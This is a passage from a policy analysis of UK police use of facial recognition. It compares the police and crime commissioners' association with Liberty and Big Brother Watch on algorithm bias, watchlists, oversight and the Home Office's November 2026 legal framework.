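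These findings give the association the evidence it lacked in December 2025. The Home Office had based its defence on two human checks and further enquiries, but inspectors found that some investigators did not understand why the enquiries were necessary. The findings also make it harder to say that no individual case had gone wrong, though the coverage gives no number of wrongful arrests. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, forces and agencies made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The match rate in the NPCC's documents is lower, at 56%, but the two figures may not cover the same systems.

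The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory has also tested. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the algorithm had "no statistically significant bias". In its written summary, the department was more careful, saying that police could use the new algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups. The difference matters because the choice of setting was the problem in 2024, and police could still choose a threshold that brings back unequal errors, even with a better algorithm.

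The department planned operational tests for early 2026 and expected the new system to come into use that year. But inspectors reported in November that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that forces were using the old algorithm during the inspection.

### What the association told the police conference

In its March 2026 presentation to the Digital Policing Conference, the APCC described commissioners as the public's voice in policing, who scrutinise the use of AI, arrange local ethical governance and make sure forces are open about using it. Its slides listed bias, privacy and accuracy among the risks but did not mention facial recognition or the dispute over the PND.

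The leads presented polling by CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. It found that 64% of the public thought police use of AI was beneficial and 75% wanted mandatory accountability in place before deployment, but only about 20% believed it already was. The leads reasonably concluded that policing had work to do, but the 20% figure also reflects on commissioners, since the same slides described accountability as their job.

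They also welcomed the government's new National Centre for AI in Policing, which will receive £115 million over three years. They wanted "tripartite governance" for it, which in British policing means that the Home Office, chief constables and commissioners share control. Commissioners would scrutinise the centre and help chief constables buy technology ethically. This would address the gap that the PND episode exposed by giving commissioners a say in national decisions. However, the presentation is weak evidence that local oversight already works, because it lists methods of oversight without an example of one that changed a force's plans.

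### Three local cases

North Yorkshire is the most detailed example. When the force proposed to use live facial recognition, Jo Coles, the deputy mayor for policing, asked about data, locations, independent scrutiny, the legal basis, cost and "mission creep", and wanted the answers made public. Coles then published the force's replies point by point.

The force said it would delete data from alerts within 24 hours, would not share any with private companies, and would notify her office before each deployment. It also said it could not simply adopt neighbouring West Yorkshire's whole watchlist, and would need intelligence that the people on it were likely to attend.

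Other replies left the question open. The force gave no cost estimate and said the money would come from operational budgets. It named events, transport hubs and areas with specific threats as possible locations, and suggested that some York race meetings might qualify. Each deployment would need a written justification, which is a firmer limit than South Wales Police had in 2017, but a resident could not tell from the reply where the cameras were likely to be. The force planned to consult its ethics board and have the board review the records after deployments. Coles asked how scrutiny would prevent the unnecessary targeting of particular groups, but neither her published questions nor the replies covered the match threshold or error rates by ethnicity.

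Clare Moody, the commissioner for Avon and Somerset, became involved earlier. According to Avon and Somerset Police (2026), she brought together community leaders, academics and residents to discuss how the force should govern the cameras before it announced its plans, and their discussions shaped the scrutiny arrangements. The force planned its first deployment for Bath on 25 November 2026, with equipment from South Wales Police, and Moody promised to monitor it closely. Her work is probably the best support for the association's account of what commissioners do, because she involved the public before the cameras arrived. The force did not explain in its announcement what would happen if the scrutiny found a problem.

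Hertfordshire's commissioner, Jonathan Ash-Edwards, welcomed a one-day trial of live facial recognition and called it "tried and tested technology", according to the Herts PCC's *Hertfordshire Constabulary to trial Live Facial Recognition (LFR) technology* (2025). He would question the chief constable at a webcast meeting on 11 December 2025 and meet residents after the force announced the location, which it would do seven days before the trial. His comments appeared on 5 December, the same day as the association's statement on the PND. The two are compatible because they concern different systems, but their difference in tone shows that a national statement commits individual members to little.

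None of the three tried to stop the cameras, and none had the power to. They mostly obtained information, publicity and a process for reviewing deployments. These are worth having, and in North Yorkshire they led to commitments on record that residents can check.

### Whether forces understand what they buy

Commissioners' questions are useful only if forces can answer them well. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, warned in a letter of 13 May 2026 that forces were buying powerful biometric and AI tools without fully understanding them. He had spoken directly to such forces or heard about them, according to Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026). His office's 2022 survey had found no evidence that forces applied their standard decision-making model when they bought public surveillance cameras.

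The survey is several years old and covered camera systems generally, and Webster did not name the forces he had in mind. But his warning is consistent with the NPCC's scientific adviser telling the Lords in 2021 that chief constables and commissioners were only partially informed. It also weakens the association's claim that commissioners can support ethical procurement, because most of what a commissioner knows about a product comes from the force that wants to buy it.

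The ICO's Keaney wrote in August 2026 that a growing number of forces were introducing live facial recognition without having used it in public before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO urged forces that use live systems to improve their data governance.

Webster said that inspecting all 43 forces properly every year had always been "an impossible task" for his small team. He supported central purchasing, which could bring more expertise to each decision, and wanted the body that will replace his office to have a legal basis for inspections. The government has since announced an independent watchdog for police technology. Webster also feared that abolishing police and crime commissioners and merging forces would draw attention away from such oversight.

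## What the law should say: the association compared with Liberty and Big Brother Watch

On 4 December 2025, the day it published the laboratory's findings on the PND algorithm, the Home Office (2025) opened a public consultation on what a law on facial recognition should contain, which ran until 12 February 2026. Liberty and Big Brother Watch both replied at length. The APCC may have replied too, but its known views come from its 2021 written evidence, its December 2025 statement and its March 2026 presentation, which do not answer several of the consultation's questions.

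The three organisations agree that existing law is inadequate, but for different reasons. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) gives both reasons, saying that current law gives the police too little confidence to use the technology where appropriate, and the public too little confidence that the police use it responsibly. The association's 2021 request for a "clearer basis" for police decisions was mainly about police confidence, while Liberty and Big Brother Watch are concerned with public confidence.

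### From the 2020 ruling to the consultation

On the day of the Bridges judgment, Big Brother Watch's *Response to Court of Appeal judgment in Dr Bridges' challenge* (2020) called for "a legislative ban on live facial recognition". A ban went well beyond the ruling, which let forces fix the problem by publishing proper criteria.

Liberty, whose lawyers acted for Bridges, thinks the police did not fix it. Its response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), calls the guidance that followed the ruling "at the very best insufficient". Its best evidence is that every live Met deployment in 2025 used a watchlist of between 14,919 and 16,883 people, with almost no difference between Woolwich and Wembley, on opposite sides of London. If officers were choosing people they expected to find at each place, the lists should vary much more. Liberty's investigative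 unit also found that forces had put hundreds of children, some as young as 12, on watchlists and could not say exactly how many or why.

When news broke in December 2025 that police had knowingly returned to a biased PND setting, Liberty (2025) told the government to stop the rollout of facial recognition until safeguards were in place. The association had condemned the same bias a few days earlier but did not ask police to suspend anything.

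### What each group would permit

Both groups take the European Union's AI Act as their model. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, such as murder, rape and armed robbery. A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

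Liberty thinks this is broadly the right balance. It would also ban facial recognition at protests completely and require a separate watchlist for each deployment, based on intelligence that the people listed may be there. It also wants 14 days' public notice, except in urgent cases. Forces often announce a deployment on social media the same morning, and Liberty found that one such post, about Croydon, had only 350 views two days later.

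Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* goes further and asks Parliament to prohibit live facial recognition. The group argues that people in Britain do not have to identify themselves to the police unless the police suspect them of something, and that live cameras reverse this by checking everyone who walks past. If Parliament will not prohibit it, the group would accept the EU rules as a minimum, and would require police to try less intrusive methods, such as visiting a suspect's home, before putting anyone on a watchlist.

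Big Brother Watch also wants the Act to name the crimes that justify live facial recognition. If the law relied only on sentence length, a later government could expand the cameras' use by lengthening sentences, without any debate about surveillance. The Met's present threshold is loose and excludes little, because it treats any recordable offence as serious if an adult could receive a year in prison for it.

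Big Brother Watch wants the same law to stop shops from using live recognition, while Liberty would deal with businesses separately unless their use leads to police action.

### Why opponents of the cameras wrote rules for them

In the 2026 King's Speech, which set out its plans for legislation, the government announced that a Police Reform Bill would include a framework for facial recognition. Liberty welcomed the commitment and asked for rigorous oversight. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that eleven organisations sent the Home Office a list of their minimum conditions in June. The signatories of Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* include Liberty, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the End Violence Against Women Coalition and Rights of Women. The two women's organisations are notable signatories because the Home Office presents the cameras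 as a way to protect women.

Big Brother Watch can consistently propose rules for a technology it wants to ban, because it would prefer strict limits to the present arrangement, in which forces largely write their own policies. Once ministers had decided to legislate for continued use, a ban was unlikely, and only repeating the demand for one would have left the details to people who want more cameras. The joint statement's signatories described their conditions as pragmatic and said that many of them still regard the technology as an unacceptable risk in many contexts.

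The conditions would also end most of the Met's current live use. An officer would need reasonable grounds to believe that each person on the watchlist would be at the location. Police would also have to try other ways of finding each person and record the attempts, except when acting against a threat to life or a terrorist attack. No force could do that for 16,000 people, so a lawful watchlist would probably contain a handful of names.

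At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the system to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office. Under the joint conditions, being on the register would not be enough to put someone on a watchlist, so police would probably have missed those seven breaches. They would also not have stopped the other 79 people.

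The joint list is a compromise, and in places it is weaker than Liberty's own position. Its ban on live use at protests does not apply when police are trying to stop a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, but Liberty had told the Home Office that no use at protests could be justified. Elsewhere the list is stricter than European law, although the signatories call the two comparable. The EU test is based on the maximum sentence for the offence, whereas the signatories would require that the individual suspect could reasonably expect at least four years in prison. This would exclude many people wanted for crimes with long maximum sentences.

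The groups also took a risk by publishing conditions, because ministers could adopt the easy ones and claim the groups' support. They tried to prevent this by saying that the safeguards "interlock" and that Parliament had to put them in the Act rather than in codes that ministers can easily change.

### Rules for searching stored photographs

Neither group asked for a ban on retrospective searches. Liberty would allow them for "qualifying offences", the legal list of mainly sexual, violent, terrorist and burglary offences that already determines whose DNA and fingerprints police may keep. Big Brother Watch started from the same list. The joint statement added the expected sentence of four years and limited searches to adult suspects. Read literally, this would stop police from using a face search to identify a dead body or a missing child, which is hard to justify on privacy grounds.

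The groups also want to restrict which photographs police can search. Forces have secretly searched the passport database since at least 2019, and Liberty's investigative unit counted more than a thousand searches in the two years to May 2025. The Home Office suggested in its consultation that police might search passport and immigration photographs to investigate serious offences, safeguard people, or identify those who are injured or dead. Liberty objected that people supplied these pictures to travel or prove their immigration status, and that the proposed conditions would make such searches routine.

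In its December statement on this kind of search, the association discussed accuracy and openness but did not say which crimes should justify a search or which databases police should be able to use.

| Question | APCC | Liberty | Big Brother Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is existing law enough? | Asked for a clearer legal basis in 2021 | No | No |
| Should police use live recognition? | No known national position | Only in listed exceptions | No, but EU limits as a minimum if Parliament allows it |
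| For which purposes, and with what watchlists? | No known national position | Serious crimes, threats to life, missing people and some victims, with a list made for each deployment | As a fallback, listed serious crimes, after police have tried other methods |
| Who approves a live deployment? | No known national position; one lead in 2021 would leave operational decisions to chief constables | A court or independent authority | A court or independent authority |
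| How should bias be controlled? | Independent assessment before use and oversight afterwards | A regulator sets tests and thresholds | A regulator sets testing standards and anti-bias rules |
| Who oversees the police? | Commissioners locally, with a share in national governance | A new regulator with power to compel compliance | A new regulator that also covers private use |

The three are closest on bias. All want independent testing of the software, but the two campaign groups also want rules on how police use it afterwards. Liberty points out that no law requires police to keep the match threshold at a level that reduces racial differences, and the PND reversal shows what can happen without such a law. Big Brother Watch raises a similar concern about live systems. In the laboratory's 2023 test, the live algorithm wrongly flagged 13 black and Asian people and no white people at a threshold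 of 0.60. The Home Office and the police cite the same test as showing no statistically significant difference. Big Brother Watch also objects that the laboratory tested one algorithm, while some forces use others.

### Local oversight and independent authorisation

The association differs most from Liberty and Big Brother Watch over who should control the cameras. It wants commissioners to have more influence, while neither group's scheme gave commissioners any role.

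There is a good case for local democratic oversight. Residents can vote out a commissioner who ignores them, and a commissioner can look at the whole pattern of a force's use. A judge would usually see one application at a time and might approve each of the 24 operations in Croydon without considering their combined effect on the town. Liberty itself worries about this cumulative effect. The joint conditions would require forces to publish how much public space they cover each quarter, but do not list this among the things an authorising body must consider. A commissioner, unlike a judge, can also ask whether the money would be better spent on more officers.

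The main reply is that a commissioner cannot refuse a deployment. Elections also do little to protect the people most likely to suffer from errors, because most voters may be happy with cameras whose mistakes fall mainly on a minority. Children cannot vote, and many people who walk through a city centre vote somewhere else.

Independent authorisation would address these weaknesses by requiring a binding decision before the scan. Police would have to give written reasons to someone who does not share their interest in making arrests. British law already requires such authorisation for other intrusive methods. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, both a minister and a judicial commissioner must approve some warrants. The association should already be somewhat familiar with the idea, since one of its leads, Darryl Preston, offered an earlier surveillance law as a model in 2021.

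Opponents can reply that surveillance warrants mostly concern secret methods, whereas police put up signs around live cameras, and that the Court of Appeal thought the effect on each passer-by negligible. An authorising body would also usually hear only the police's side. These are reasonable objections, but they are not reasons for police alone to decide who goes on a list of 16,000 people. The number of applications would not be a serious obstacle for live use, since the Met's 231 deployments in 2025 amount to fewer than five a week, although checking the grounds for every name would take much longer if watchlists stayed at their present size. Retrospective searches are too numerous, at about 690 a day in 2024, and Liberty accepts that independent approval of each one is not feasible.

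Parliament could create both systems. An authorising body could refuse an unjustified deployment, and a commissioner could question whether the force should be deploying so often. But commissioners can already ask questions, and no one outside the police currently has to approve a live deployment, so independent authorisation would add more than oversight by commissioners.

### The government's proposals of November 2026

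The Home Office had promised a reply within 12 weeks but published it on 4 November 2026, about six months late. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Home Office received 1,261 online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also draws on a survey of 3,920 adults and on meetings with interested groups. The groups included "commissioners", which could mean police and crime commissioners, the biometrics commissioner or both.

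The government intends to create a statutory framework, a code of practice that all forces must follow, and a single independent oversight body. The body would absorb the existing oversight roles, advise on standards and monitor compliance. The Home Office said that in extreme cases it could take enforcement action that might lead a court to stop a force from using a technology. The law would require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. Businesses would have a separate code.

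This gives the association the legislation it requested in 2021 and the independent testing it requested in 2025. Liberty and Big Brother Watch get primary legislation and a regulator with real powers. The injunction is almost exactly what was requested in the joint statement, and it could matter in a case like the PND reversal. But the Home Office now expects the replacement PND algorithm to be available to forces from 2027, a year later than planned.

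The proposals do much less to limit when police can use the cameras. The Home Office said the law would allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". On a busy London shopping street, this is nearly always true. According to Big Brother Watch, forces' current policies already let them choose a location because one person on the watchlist is likely to be there, so the new test may be no stricter. Under the joint statement, police would need reasonable grounds for every name on the watchlist.

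The department's announcement included no ban by default, no list of crimes, no independent approval of deployments and no special rule for protests. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use the technology for an unpaid parking fine, for example, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The two groups would exclude far more. Liberty asked the government to stop the rollout, but it has spent £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans.

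The framework would also cover other public bodies that use the technology for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. Liberty wanted the law to cover these bodies. Big Brother Watch wanted to prevent them from using facial recognition, but the new law may authorise them to do so.

The announcement does not mention commissioners, so it does not address the association's wish for a larger role. The new regulator is also closer to the central direction that Alun Michael, then an APCC lead, warned the Lords against in 2021.

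Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plans but thought they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), issued on 17 November, he asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code. He asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether each use of the technology works and is acceptable, and what meaningful oversight would involve in practice. He also asked how national standards would emerge, how the rules for businesses would be enforced, and whether the new body would have enough resources.

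The first question matters most to the two campaign groups because a limit in a code may be easier to relax than one in the Act, which binds ministers until Parliament changes it. The answer depends on the text of the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament when Webster wrote.

### The abolition of commissioners

The government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners when their current terms end in May 2028. Mayors would take over their work in areas that have them, and boards of council leaders would elsewhere. Most of the association's members would therefore lose their posts soon after the new law came into force, if Parliament passed it on time.

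The government is also considering merging police forces. According to Police Professional, Webster told the official review of force structures that his inspectors could visit each force every two years if there were fewer than 20 instead of 43. But mergers would make local scrutiny harder, because each mayor or board would oversee a force covering a larger area.

Abolition need not end that scrutiny. Jo Coles, who asked the detailed questions about live cameras in North Yorkshire, is a deputy mayor working under the model that the government wants to extend. London has had a mayor in charge for years, but the Met never submitted a business case for the technology. This suggests that the office matters less than what its holder asks for and what the force must hand over. The government has not said whether the new regulator would have to give mayors and boards its test results, or tell them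 when police change a threshold.
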